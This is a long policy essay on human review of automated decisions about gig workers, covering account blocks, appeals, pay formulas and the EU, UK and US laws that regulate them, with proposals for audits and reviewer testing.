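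That protection could make a reviewer more willing to lift a block. If a wrong unblocking brought Daniel only twice as much trouble as a wrong confirmation, instead of ten times as much, he would lift a block once he was 67% sure of the driver's innocence, not 91%. The protection is harder to apply to a quota, because a manager who expects everyone to close 60 cases a shift isn't obviously punishing anyone for overriding.

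It is also unclear whether the requirements on authority and protection cover Daniel, since they apply to people in charge of "oversight and evaluation". An agent who answers individual appeals might count, but a platform could argue that the phrase means only the team that monitors the system as a whole. National laws could remove the doubt by explicitly including appeal reviewers.

### Which decisions a person must take

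Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other equally damaging decision. Article 11 adds rights to an explanation, written reasons and a review, but how far these rights apply depends on the type of decision.

| Decision | Must a person take it? | Written reasons by the day it takes effect? | Explanation and review on request? |
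|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pay for a job | No | Only if it affects an essential aspect of the contract | Yes |
| Refusing payment for work done | Only if it is as damaging as a suspension | Yes | Yes |
| Suspending an account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terminating an account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry on written reasons for pay is debatable because another EU directive, on transparent working conditions, treats remuneration as an essential aspect of employment. A worker could therefore argue that a new pricing formula requires written reasons. A court would be much less likely to require a written statement for every £11.20 offer.

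The word "restrict" may apply broadly. The directive's preamble describes a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to jobs. If software stops offering a courier good orders after one bad rating, that might therefore require a person's decision. But restrictions are hard to distinguish from ordinary allocation, because every job given to one courier is unavailable to others.

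Article 10(5) would have made the overnight block in Samira's case unlawful if no human had taken part in it. If a passenger reports a drunk driver at two in the morning, the platform therefore needs an employee on duty who can suspend the account. A large company can arrange night cover, but it may be tempted to have one person click through hundreds of flags.

The directive does not say how much thought a person must give a decision to count as having "taken" it. The Amsterdam appeal court's test would be a natural choice, and failing it would have heavier consequences than under the GDPR. The GDPR still lets a platform whose reviewer was only symbolic try to justify the decision as necessary for the contract, an exception that Article 10(5) of the directive does not include.

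### Reasons, review and correction

Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority for that role. If they are dissatisfied, they can request a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. A union can make the request for them where national law allows.

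On a plain reading, this right to a review covers fares. It applies to the decisions in the first paragraph of Article 11, which begins with any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and the definition of such systems includes pricing. A driver in Khurram's position could demand a reasoned reply about a fare of £90 for 240 miles, and the platform could answer, in detail and on time, that its formula produced that fare and he accepted it.

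Article 11 is titled "Human review", but its text requires only that "the platform" review the decision. The title and preamble suggest that the reviewer must be a person, and it would be odd for the software to review its own decisions. But the text doesn't require someone new, or someone who hasn't seen the first result, so the employee who approved a suspension could apparently also review it.

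The duty to put things right is the strongest part of Article 11, but it also has the most important limit, because it applies only when a decision "infringes the rights" of the worker. The platform must then correct the decision, or offer adequate compensation if correction is impossible, and take steps to avoid similar decisions. But a decision can be wrong without infringing a right. If a self-employed driver's contract lets the platform end it for any reason, ending it because of a mistaken belief that the driver padded trips may not breach the contract. The driver might still rely on the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate, since a false fraud label is inaccurate personal data.

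Employees are better placed to challenge a removal because many countries protect them against unfair dismissal. The best-known part of the directive, its presumption of employment, therefore matters for appeals. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes an employment relationship and the platform has to disprove it. A driver who gains employee status then has a standard by which a reviewer or judge can find a removal unfair.

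The deadlines are poorly matched, because a platform can reply to a worker's request for review on time and still miss the deadline for correcting its decision. It must reply within two weeks of the request, but it must correct an infringing decision within two weeks of making it. If a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 24 March.

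Some self-employed workers cannot use Article 11 because it excludes "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries. These are people who offer goods or services to consumers through an intermediary in the course of business. A self-employed cleaner who finds households through an app might be one. It is less clear whether Uber drivers are, because the Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service and was more than an online intermediary. The 2019 regulation has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. The exclusion does not apply to Article 10, so a person must still decide whether to close a business user's account.

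### A platform that follows every procedure and reinstates nobody

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 drivers in a year, 100 of them by mistake. An employee approves each removal, and the app sends written reasons the same day. All 100 wrongly removed drivers ask for a review, and within two weeks each receives a detailed letter confirming the removal. The platform also completes its evaluation on schedule and finds no problem.

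That platform would have met most of the duties in Articles 9 to 11 on paper. But if any of the 100 removals infringed a right, the platform would have broken the directive's duty to correct it. However, the platform itself is the first to judge whether a decision was unlawful, and its routine paperwork would not reveal mistakes.

The directive provides for outside enforcement. Article 18 requires access to timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution, with compensation. Unions and other bodies can bring cases on behalf of workers, and courts can order a platform to hand over evidence, including confidential records. If the Amsterdam judges had been able to issue such an order and had done so, they might have seen what the Kraków team actually did. Article 22 protects workers from retaliation for complaining, which matters to those who fear that disputing a payment will look like fraud.

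Data protection authorities enforce the rules on algorithms where personal data is concerned, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. They would have limited information, though. Article 17 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to report how many people work through them and, on request, average hours and income, but not the number of deactivations, appeals or reversals.

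The gap is wider for pay because the directive sets no minimum rate and no limit on how much pay may vary between workers, so a low fare often infringes no right. Minimum wage law could provide such a right for drivers who count as employees. Platforms also have to consult employees' representatives before major changes to their automated systems, and a large platform may have to pay for an expert to help the representatives. A union could then object to a pricing rule before it affects anyone, but consultation does not give the union a veto.

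### Four countries on time, or perhaps three

A directive binds governments, so a worker generally can't enforce the rights in it against a private company until their country writes them into national law.

All but four EU countries missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), published by EUobserver. A Hungarian article based on the same count, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Other reports support the list. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing on 1 December, counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Lithuania's parliament voted that same day, by 93 to 3 with 10 abstentions, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, which carries the parliament's press release.

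The directive required states to bring their laws into force by 2 December. Lithuania had adopted a law by then, but the headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio* dates the changes from January.

Haász reports that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. France's labour minister had said the country would be late. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight states, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

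In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, saw an "urgent need for action" and asked the government for a bill before the deadline. It suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the idea because subcontractors stand between couriers and platforms. Subcontracting also complicates oversight, because if the platform's app evaluates a courier and a subcontractor dismisses him, each company can say that the other made the decision. The directive requires equal protection for people who work through intermediaries but leaves member states to decide how to provide it.

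*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take states that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that the Court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistleblowers. That fine came more than three years after the directive's deadline, so the threat may not make governments act faster this winter.

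### Estonia's law beside the minimum

Estonia's economy ministry set out to transpose the directive minimally, according to Baltic News' *Bolt*, and Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, said the draft would change little for it. The ministry also expected no significant effect on the business models of Bolt and its competitor Wolt, according to ERR News' *Bolt*. A ministry adviser added that workers would first have to want employment contracts, and that courts or labour dispute committees would then decide each case.

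ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped* reports that Wolt complained that one clause seemed to presume an employment contract whenever platform work was paid.

*Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reports that under the law, platforms must explain how automated decisions affect workers, and workers get more ways to contest those decisions. Articles 9 and 11 of the directive already contain both provisions. If the rest of the law follows the ministry's plan, it will also have the same gaps as the directive, including the lack of any standard for a fair price.

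The chair of the Lithuanian parliament's human rights committee said the country was going slightly beyond the minimum, but ELTA does not identify the extra provisions. The duties ELTA describes match the directive's own: proper human supervision of automated decisions and more information for workers. Another senior member said the package was worth passing even if it fell short of the original plan.

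Slovakia's parliament approved its law in September, according to Teraz.sk's *Podmienky práce pre digitálne platformy sa sprísnia* (2026), and the president signed it on 14 October. Platforms there must register their activity with the national labour inspectorate and supply data such as worker numbers, income and working time, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026). These requirements are close to the directive's own list. An inspectorate that already collects those figures could add appeals and reversals with fairly little extra work, and the directive lets states exceed its minimum.

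Some governments may instead weaken existing labour law, and Stawiska reports that unions fear plans to do so. Governments may not use the directive to justify lowering protection, but they can usually find another reason.

### The AI Act and the proposal for all workers

The EU's AI Act may protect workers whom the Platform Work Directive doesn't, such as a supermarket worker whose shifts come from scheduling software. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit people, to decide promotions, dismissals or the terms of work, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor performance.

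Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell workers before using the system on them. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

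These oversight duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. Until then, an employer can run such a system without meeting these duties.

When the duties do apply, an employer could satisfy them without reversing a single decision, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system but doesn't require them to use that power. The AI Act gives workers no internal appeal against their employer and no right to have a wrong decision corrected. It also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A simple rule that flags every third long detour might therefore fall outside the Act, though the Platform Work Directive would cover it.

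In December 2025 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would cover all workers. Parliament wanted the law to require a person to make decisions on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, discipline and changes in pay. The resolution is only a request, because the Commission alone can propose such a law.

Requiring a human to decide pay changes would go beyond Article 10(5), and it suits a salaried worker whose pay changes once a year. With dynamic pay, every offer could count as a change, so a workable version would have to require a human to decide the pricing rule rather than each offer. Even then, an employer could comply by having a manager approve whatever the software proposed.

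### Britain after the Data (Use and Access) Act

Samira works in Leeds, so she has none of these EU rights. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and its new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. They allow most significant automated decisions, which the old law generally banned, but set tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

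In return, the company must inform people about such decisions and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only when there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, which keeps the threshold that caused so much trouble in the Dutch cases. Under the Act, anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can define the term further by regulation.

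The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, gave a fuller account in its guidance on AI, which predates the Act. Its test closely resembles the one in the 2018 European guidelines. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they should not apply recommendations routinely. The test covers how Daniel reviewed cases, so he could pass it even if all his decisions were wrong.

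If the employee who rejected Samira's appeal gave the file genuine attention, the company has a good claim to have followed the Act, even though she is still locked out.

Employment law gives her few further arguments. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the Uber drivers who had sued were "workers", a status that brings the minimum wage and holiday pay but no protection against unfair dismissal. She could argue that the fraud label is inaccurate personal data, but unlike an employee, she could not ask an employment tribunal to decide whether removing her was fair.

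### Colorado and California

Colorado's law on drivers' deactivations is separate from its broader legislation on automated decisions. In 2024 the state passed an AI statute that covered employment among other fields, but postponed its start date. In May 2026 it replaced the statute with a narrower one that applies from January 2027. The new law gives people the right to get an explanation of an adverse decision, correct wrong data and ask for human review. The right to correct data is the most concrete, since a wrong licence date, for example, is easy to prove. However, a reviewer can accept the correction and still reach the same decision.

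California has two sets of regulations that affect employers. The first, in force since October 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to automated employment tools and requires employers to keep the relevant records for four years. It is one of the few rules here that govern results. An employer whose software unlawfully discriminates breaks the law even if someone carefully reviewed its output. But the rule doesn't protect a driver whom the software wrongly flags for reasons unrelated to race, sex or another protected trait.

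The second comes from the state's privacy agency. From January 2027, larger businesses that use software to replace human judgement in significant decisions must notify people and, on request, explain the software's role. Those decisions include suspension, dismissal, and the allocation of work and pay. The rules cover independent contractors as well as employees.

Under the regulations, human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If someone meets all three conditions, the rules no longer apply. If nobody does, workers can generally opt out of the automated decision, unless the business offers an appeal to a reviewer who can overturn it. The regulations don't require that reviewer to overturn any particular share of decisions.

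Pay gets weaker protection here as well. A business that uses software solely to allocate work or set compensation does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, provided the software works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A Californian driver will be able to ask how the software set his pay, but under this exemption the company may not have to reconsider it.

California's legislature had tried to go further on dismissals with SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The governor vetoed it in October 2025. Even if it had become law, it would mainly have put a person in the position Daniel already holds.

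## What a substantive oversight requirement would contain

California enacted SB 947 in September 2026, a year after its governor vetoed a bill on the same subject. The law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. Under a rule like this, a fraud score alone would not be enough to remove Samira. But Daniel could count the map as supporting information, even though it comes from the system that flagged her, and a duty to "corroborate" encourages him to look for evidence supporting the block rather than consider the photograph.

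A wrong decision stands if any stage of the review fails, so an oversight requirement meant to change outcomes has to cover every stage. For suspensions and removals, the requirement needs nine parts.

| Requirement | Failure it answers | What an inspector would do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence beyond the score | The reviewer checks the software against its own data | Hide the score in 50 closed files and see whether enough remains to decide them |
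| Enough time | Quotas allow only a glance | Compare the minutes spent and documents opened with what skilled investigators need |
| Competence | The reviewer cannot recognise the mistake | Check each reviewer's results on test files, by type of error |
| Power to overrule | The reviewer sees the mistake but cannot fix it | Watch a reviewer restore an account, and count reversals that a colleague later cancelled |
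| Independence | The person deciding gains by upholding the block | Read the bonus rules and confirm that someone new hears the appeal |
| Reasons | The worker cannot answer the accusation | Give an outsider only the letter and ask what evidence would disprove it |
| Decision on hold during review | The worker loses income before anyone has checked | Compare the times of the notice, the review and the block |
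| Repayment of losses | Delay and error cost only the worker | Trace 30 reinstated workers through the payment records |
| Reopening of similar cases | One worker wins and the same mistake stands for the rest | Take ten confirmed errors and search for others the same rule flagged |

### What the reviewer needs

An inspector can only check records that the company keeps. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a memo on payroll and scheduling software, argues that regulators need to see a "decision trail": the data sources, the rule or threshold, what changed, and who made or approved the change. For Samira's block, this would include the location trace, the limit on long detours, the switch from active to blocked, and the name of whoever approved it. The trail would let an inspector reconstruct the decision, but it would not show that the road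 was closed. To find that out, the reviewer needs access to outside sources such as traffic notices, and must be required to open whatever the worker sends.

Setting a minimum review time for each type of case, based on tests, would work better than a single legal minimum. An expired licence takes a minute to check, while a disputed assault may take days, and a reviewer who must spend ten minutes on every file can leave it open while doing something else. If tests show that reviewers catch 30% of planted errors in eight minutes, 60% in 20 and 62% in 40, then 20 minutes is a sensible minimum for that type of case.

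The usual objection is cost, which the California Chamber of Commerce raised against SB 947. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 disputed fraud cases a week would take 333 hours, or about nine full-time reviewers. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs £25, moving from eight minutes to 20 adds £5 a case. An innocent driver who is locked out for two weeks loses about £1,500, so the extra time is worth its cost if it prevents one such lockout in every 300 cases. But the company would pay for a benefit that goes to the driver. A small firm with a dozen disputes a year can't keep a specialist team and would probably have to share one with other firms.

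Giving reviewers authority costs less. They should be able to lift a block without a colleague's approval, and upholding a decision on the review screen should take as much work as reversing it.

### Independence and inconsistent judgement

A platform with plenty of drivers loses little when it removes a good one, but risks bad publicity if it keeps a dangerous one. Employees who review appeals will probably lean toward removal too. The company can reduce this bias by assigning each appeal to someone who has not seen the first decision, and by paying no bonuses for closing cases or upholding removals. A bonus for every reversal would be just as bad. Because the company still employs the reviewer, the last appeal should go to an outsider whose decision binds the company, as in Washington's scheme.

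Two careful human reviewers can also disagree about the same file, while software gives the same answer every time. An inspector can measure this inconsistency by having two reviewers decide 100 files separately. If they disagree on 20, at least 20 of their 200 decisions are wrong, so the error rate is at least 10% whatever the right answers are. If neither answer is clearly wrong, the rule is too vague to justify taking away someone's income. Software can be consistent and still be wrong, though, because a fraud rule that ignores road closures makes the same mistake about every driver on the diversion.

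### Reasons that do not help fraudsters

A letter saying that Samira "lengthened trips on purpose" is too vague for her to answer. If it gave the date, the route, the 6.5 miles she drove and the five miles the software expected, she would know which photograph to send. These details would tell her nothing new about the trip.

Companies say that detailed reasons teach fraudsters how to avoid detection, and this is a reasonable concern about thresholds. A driver who knows that the third long detour in a month triggers a flag can safely pad two trips a month. If 1,000 drivers each added £5 to two trips, passengers would overpay by £10,000 a month. The company could therefore give the worker the facts of the disputed trips and show the threshold only to the inspector or arbitrator. It could also randomly check a few drivers who stay below the threshold. In the EU it may have to tell the worker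 more, because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment entitles people to an explanation of the procedure the software actually used.

The same arrangement deals with most of the trade-secret objection. A company does not need to keep trade secrets from its own reviewers, and inspectors can work under a duty of confidentiality.

### Who bears the cost of waiting

If review is meant to protect a worker's income, the company should normally finish it before blocking the worker. In its lawsuit against New York City, Uber attacked "kangaroo proceedings" that would stop it from immediately banning accused drivers and fraudsters, according to The News International's *Uber sues NYC, claiming new 'driver protection law' risks rider safety* (2026). Delaying a ban has very different consequences for these two groups, but the complaint treats them alike.

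If a driver pads fares by £25 a week, waiting a week before blocking them costs passengers £25. An innocent driver locked out for that week loses about £760 before running costs. Waiting therefore does less financial harm than blocking at once if more than about 3% of flagged drivers are innocent. This calculation doesn't make sense for an accusation of assault, where the company should be able to suspend the driver immediately and investigate afterwards.

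Even when a company suspends a driver immediately, the driver's lost income can be limited. The company could start paying the driver's average earnings after, say, seven days. The driver would stay off the road, but the company would have a reason to investigate quickly. Some guilty drivers would be paid because an investigation was slow, but the company can limit that cost by investigating faster.

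Drivers who are cleared should also recover what they lost in the first week. Seattle's compensation formula shows that this is practical. Repayment would also change the company's incentives, because a wrongful two-week lockout would cost it £1,500, compared with £5 for a longer review.

Reopening similar cases helps workers who never appealed. If the burst water main led to 12 account blocks and three drivers challenged them, a search for the same rule, road and evening would find the other nine. The Platform Work Directive requires steps to prevent similar decisions in future, but a driver who is already locked out needs the company to review past decisions. A company could avoid this work by calling every mistake a one-off, so the inspector should run some of the searches.

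### Testing reviewers with known errors

A company could satisfy an inspector on all nine points and still miss most of its mistakes. To find out how many mistakes the reviewers catch, someone has to test them on cases with known answers.

The inspector mixes 100 wrong decisions into the ordinary queue. Some can be old removals that an arbitrator overturned, with the names and dates changed. Others can be real files in which the inspector has altered one decisive fact. The reviewers don't know which cases are tests, and the system stops their answers on the test cases from affecting any real account. If they catch 60, their measured detection rate is 60%. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

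The test also needs to include correct decisions, because otherwise a reviewer who cancelled every block would score 100%. The inspector should record whether each account would have reopened. If reviewers notice 60 errors but a fraud team refuses half of their requests to reopen accounts, review corrects only 30.

The choice of errors can greatly change a test's result. The crowdworkers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of spelling errors but 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Reviewers with the same abilities would score 72% on a test with 80 spelling errors and 20 reporting-rule errors, and 41% if the proportions were reversed. A company that designed its own test would be tempted to use mostly spelling errors. The inspector should therefore choose the mix and publish a separate detection rate for each type.

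Once the detection rate is known, the company's ordinary figures can be used to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers cancelled 30 wrong blocks last month and they catch 60% of such errors, there were probably about 50 wrong blocks, and about 20 drivers are probably still locked out. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

### Having outsiders decide the cases again

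Blind re-decision avoids that dependence by using real cases. An independent body draws a random sample of final decisions, including those nobody appealed. It removes the fraud score and the original result, gives the files to outside investigators, and lets them gather evidence and speak to the worker. It then compares their conclusions with the company's.

If the outsiders examine 300 cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. At a true rate of 1%, each case has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely, which is why statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so a clean sample of only 30 would leave an upper bound of about 10%.

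With a 1% bound, a company that removes 10,000 people a year could still be removing up to 100 of them wrongly. If the outsiders instead found 15 errors in the 300 cases, the best estimate of the error rate would be 5%, or 500 people, with a likely range of roughly 3% to 8%.

These calculations assume that the outsiders recognise every error. If they recognise only half, a clean sample of 300 puts the bound at 2%. Planting some known errors in their files therefore makes sense. Two outsiders should also decide each case separately, because one outsider's disagreement with the company might mean only that the case was difficult.

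In Chicago, fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers removed from ride-hailing platforms got their accounts back, according to city data cited in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026). That figure does not show how many removals were wrong, but reviewing a blind sample of 300 could provide an estimate. If 60 of the 300 proved wrong, that would suggest about 6,000 wrongful removals among 30,000 drivers, while at most about 1,200 drivers were reinstated.

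Re-deciding 300 cases would cost £30,000 if one investigator spent two hours on each at £50 an hour, or £60,000 with a second opinion on every case. That is a small sum for Uber but a large one for a platform with 200 removals a year. The smaller platform would need a smaller or shared sample and would have to accept a less precise result.

Someone also needs the power to collect the records. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) set out record-keeping and reporting duties for Uber and Lyft under Local Law 52 and scheduled a hearing for 5 August. The court blocked enforcement of the law two weeks before the hearing date. *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work* (Dumesnil, 2026) proposes permanent state units that would license platforms and audit their algorithms. Licensing would let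 the auditor penalise a platform that failed, for example by restricting the use of a faulty rule until the company had fixed it.

### Checking the pay rule instead of the payment

Better case review would settle some pay complaints. Vladimir, the London driver who used to calculate his pay in a spreadsheet, told the TUC that when he asks Uber to review a fare, he is nearly always told that it matches the time and distance, even when he sends screenshots showing that it does not. Zara, who drives in the Midlands, says support staff asked her for pictures when she was paid less for a job than the amount she had accepted. A reviewer with the offer log could resolve either complaint, since both concern whether Uber paid what it owed under its own rules.

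The reviewer still could not say whether the offer was too low. Someone has to examine the pricing rule to determine that, preferably before the rule takes effect. A company that wanted to change its formula would run the new version on past jobs, calculate what each worker would have earned under each version, and give the results to a regulator and the workers' representatives.

#### What the Shipt Calculator found

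A 2020 pay audit shows why the average result is not enough. Shipt, a grocery service owned by the retailer Target, used to pay $5 an order plus 7.5% of the order's value, so a $50 order paid $8.75 before tips. It then began moving workers to an undisclosed formula that it said would reflect their effort more fairly. Organisers collected screenshots of workers' pay histories and spent hours typing them into a spreadsheet.

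Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe the tool they built with the organisers to replace this work. Workers texted their screenshots to an automated service that extracted the value of each order, the pay and the tip. Because the old formula was public, the researchers could calculate what each order would have paid under it. If the actual payment differed, they classed the order as paid under the new formula. The final data had 5,271 usable orders from 140 workers, including 3,119 paid under the new formula.

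On average, the new formula paid workers $0.57 more per order. Calacci and Pentland call this an 8% increase, but $0.57 is about 4% of the average payment. They may have averaged each worker's percentage change. Just over 40% of the workers had an unannounced pay cut, and for half of those the cut was at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week, so their losses did not even out.

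Workers could not have planned for the change, because some had been paid under the new formula since February, months before Shipt officially introduced it, and the researchers found no consistent pattern in who moved when. The researchers also could not tell why some workers lost pay, since they knew little about them beyond their pay and location.

The 140 workers were a tiny part of a workforce of about 200,000, and the organisers had recruited them during a campaign about pay, so the 40% may not apply to everyone. The comparison is stronger than the sample because it applies two formulas to the same order and the same worker, which rules out many of the other explanations that complicate before-and-after studies of pay. Shipt had both formulas and every order, so it could have made the comparison for its entire workforce before changing anyone's pay.

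#### Approval, gradual introduction and published results

A test on past jobs cannot show whether a new formula will change which jobs workers accept or how long they wait. After that test, the company could introduce the formula in randomly chosen areas and compare hourly pay there with hourly pay in the other areas. Platforms already experiment with prices, so this would mainly require them to announce the experiment and report what happened to workers.

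A regulator can approve the pay formula, the types of data it uses and the limits on its output, even if it can't approve every offer on a platform that makes a million a day. Small changes could go ahead after notice. For example, a change might need approval only if it would lower expected hourly pay by more than 2% for any tenth of the workforce. The 2% threshold would have to apply to the combined effect of all changes over a year, or a company could make a 10% cut in five steps.

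Platforms could show the public the effects of their formulas without disclosing the formulas themselves. They could publish hourly pay over all logged-in time for low-paid, typical and high-paid workers, and the share of the fare they keep on cheap, medium and expensive trips. An inspector would check these figures against raw trip records. Uber's weekly averages obscure the larger share it keeps on expensive trips. A table by fare would show this, and competitors would learn little from it about how the software sets prices.

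#### Data and bargaining power for workers

Worker representatives need the underlying records to check such a table. The Oxford researchers let drivers help choose what to measure, which led them to report pay under two definitions of working time. FairFare started similarly, when a Colorado drivers' union wanted evidence about unfair treatment. Union members first suspected misleading bonus offers, but documenting those would have required taking screenshots within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. The union and researchers chose to measure the take rate instead and gathered data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months.

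Some of the union's organisers believed a transparency bill had failed in 2023 because legislators trusted lobbyists who could cite the companies' internal data. A new bill passed in 2024, and the organisers said *FairFare* had influenced its wording and helped it pass. This is their own assessment, and other things may have changed between the two sessions. The researchers also cite earlier work that concluded audits alone do not make companies accountable.

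Workers who have evidence of a bad rule still need a way to change it. The TUC wants unions to have collective rights to data, and warns that dynamic pay undermines bargaining because there is no wage rate to negotiate over. Unions could instead negotiate the highest permitted take rate, the lowest hourly pay, the personal data a formula may use and the notice period for changes. The recent American laws that let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively could allow such negotiations.

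### Pay floors and the New York lockouts

A legislature can also set a pay floor without regulating the pay formula. An inspector then needs only the worker's time, miles and pay to decide whether the company broke the rule. But the protection a floor gives depends heavily on how the law defines working time. Dumesnil, a policy researcher who delivered food for several months, notes that California's floor under Proposition 22 excludes time spent waiting for orders. Dumesnil also describes enforcement as almost nonexistent, because the state's labour department says it has no jurisdiction over contractors and the attorney general does not decide individual claims.

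New York City counted waiting time when it introduced minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers. Brad Lander, who sponsored the law in 2018 as a council member and later became the city's comptroller, says it raised pay significantly without large increases in fares or passengers' waiting times. The city based each year's rates on the previous year's utilisation, the share of working time that drivers spent with passengers.

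A simplified example shows how companies could get round this. Suppose the city wants drivers to earn $30 for each logged-in hour, and a typical driver is logged in for eight hours and carries passengers for four. Utilisation is 50%, so the rate must be $60 per passenger hour, and the driver earns $240. If the company then locks the driver out of the app for an hour and 20 minutes of the waiting time, logged-in time falls to six hours and 40 minutes, and utilisation rises to 60%. The next year's rate falls to $50, and the driver earns $200 for a day that still takes eight hours.

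The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (2024) accused Uber and Lyft of doing this by locking drivers out of the app after a trip or for several hours at a time. It estimated that the higher utilisation rate could cost drivers more than $1 billion a year. Both organisations behind the statement were campaigning for drivers, so the figure is best read as an upper estimate, but the incentive follows from the formula. No appeal could have dealt with this well, because even if a reviewer let one driver back into the app, the lockouts of thousands of others would still lower everybody's rate.

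The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) instead adopted amendments meant to stop companies from manipulating driver availability and to collect more data about it. They took effect on 1 August 2025. Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance* explains that the commission no longer updates pay automatically each year from the utilisation rate. It changes the rate only when needed, through a formal process that lets companies and drivers comment. Companies must also give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting their access.

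Drivers received a 5% increase at the same time, in a city with 81,000 app drivers, according to Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025). A fixed utilisation rate gives companies much less to gain from a lockout, but it can become outdated. If drivers start waiting longer, they will be underpaid until the commission updates the rate.

Dumesnil's proposal for minimum pay for all logged-in time could create the same problem, because a company that must pay for every idle hour has a reason to let fewer people log in. Workers who are allowed to log in would earn more, but others could no longer work when they like. The rule would need limits on lockouts from the start, and probably some agreement on how many workers a platform may sign up.

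Companies have also found a way around New York's separate minimum pay for couriers. Lebowitz (2026), in *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay*, reports that large delivery companies and intermediaries are undermining it through Motoclick, a third-party delivery app. The minimum would be harder to avoid if the company taking the customer's order were responsible for the courier's pay, whoever employed the courier.

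### Banning personalised pay

A pay floor leaves companies free to offer different amounts above it. Colorado's legislature tried to end one form of this in 2026 with a bill against individualised prices and wages based on surveillance data, meaning data about a person's characteristics, behaviour or biometrics. The Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026) summarises the bill as first introduced, which covered software that assists or informs a human decision as well as software that replaces one. A company therefore could not have escaped the ban by adding a reviewer. Workers and the attorney general could both have sued.

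Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on 2 June. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Governor Polis* (2026) quotes his objection that it would "capture any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount". The US Chamber of Commerce had similarly warned in a letter, *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026), that the bill could cover ordinary pricing and compensation tools. The privacy group EPIC, which had testified for the bill, replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill contained carefully drafted exemptions for a long list of discounts.

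EPIC's reply deals mainly with shoppers. The drafting problem is real for wages, because employers have always set pay using some information about individual workers, including their experience and output. A New York State Senate bill to prohibit "surveillance wages" defines a wage-fixing algorithm as a computational process for setting or recommending pay. That definition alone does not distinguish a simple mileage formula from software that exploits a driver's past behaviour.

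A narrower ban could require platforms to offer the same pay for the same job at the same time and place, whoever receives the offer. Fees could still rise for everyone near a stadium after a concert. An inspector with access to the pricing software would enter one trip with 1,000 different driver histories and see whether the offer changed. The test would show whether couriers like Claude, a Midlands courier in the TUC report, are right to believe that someone who keeps accepting £3 jobs will keep getting them.

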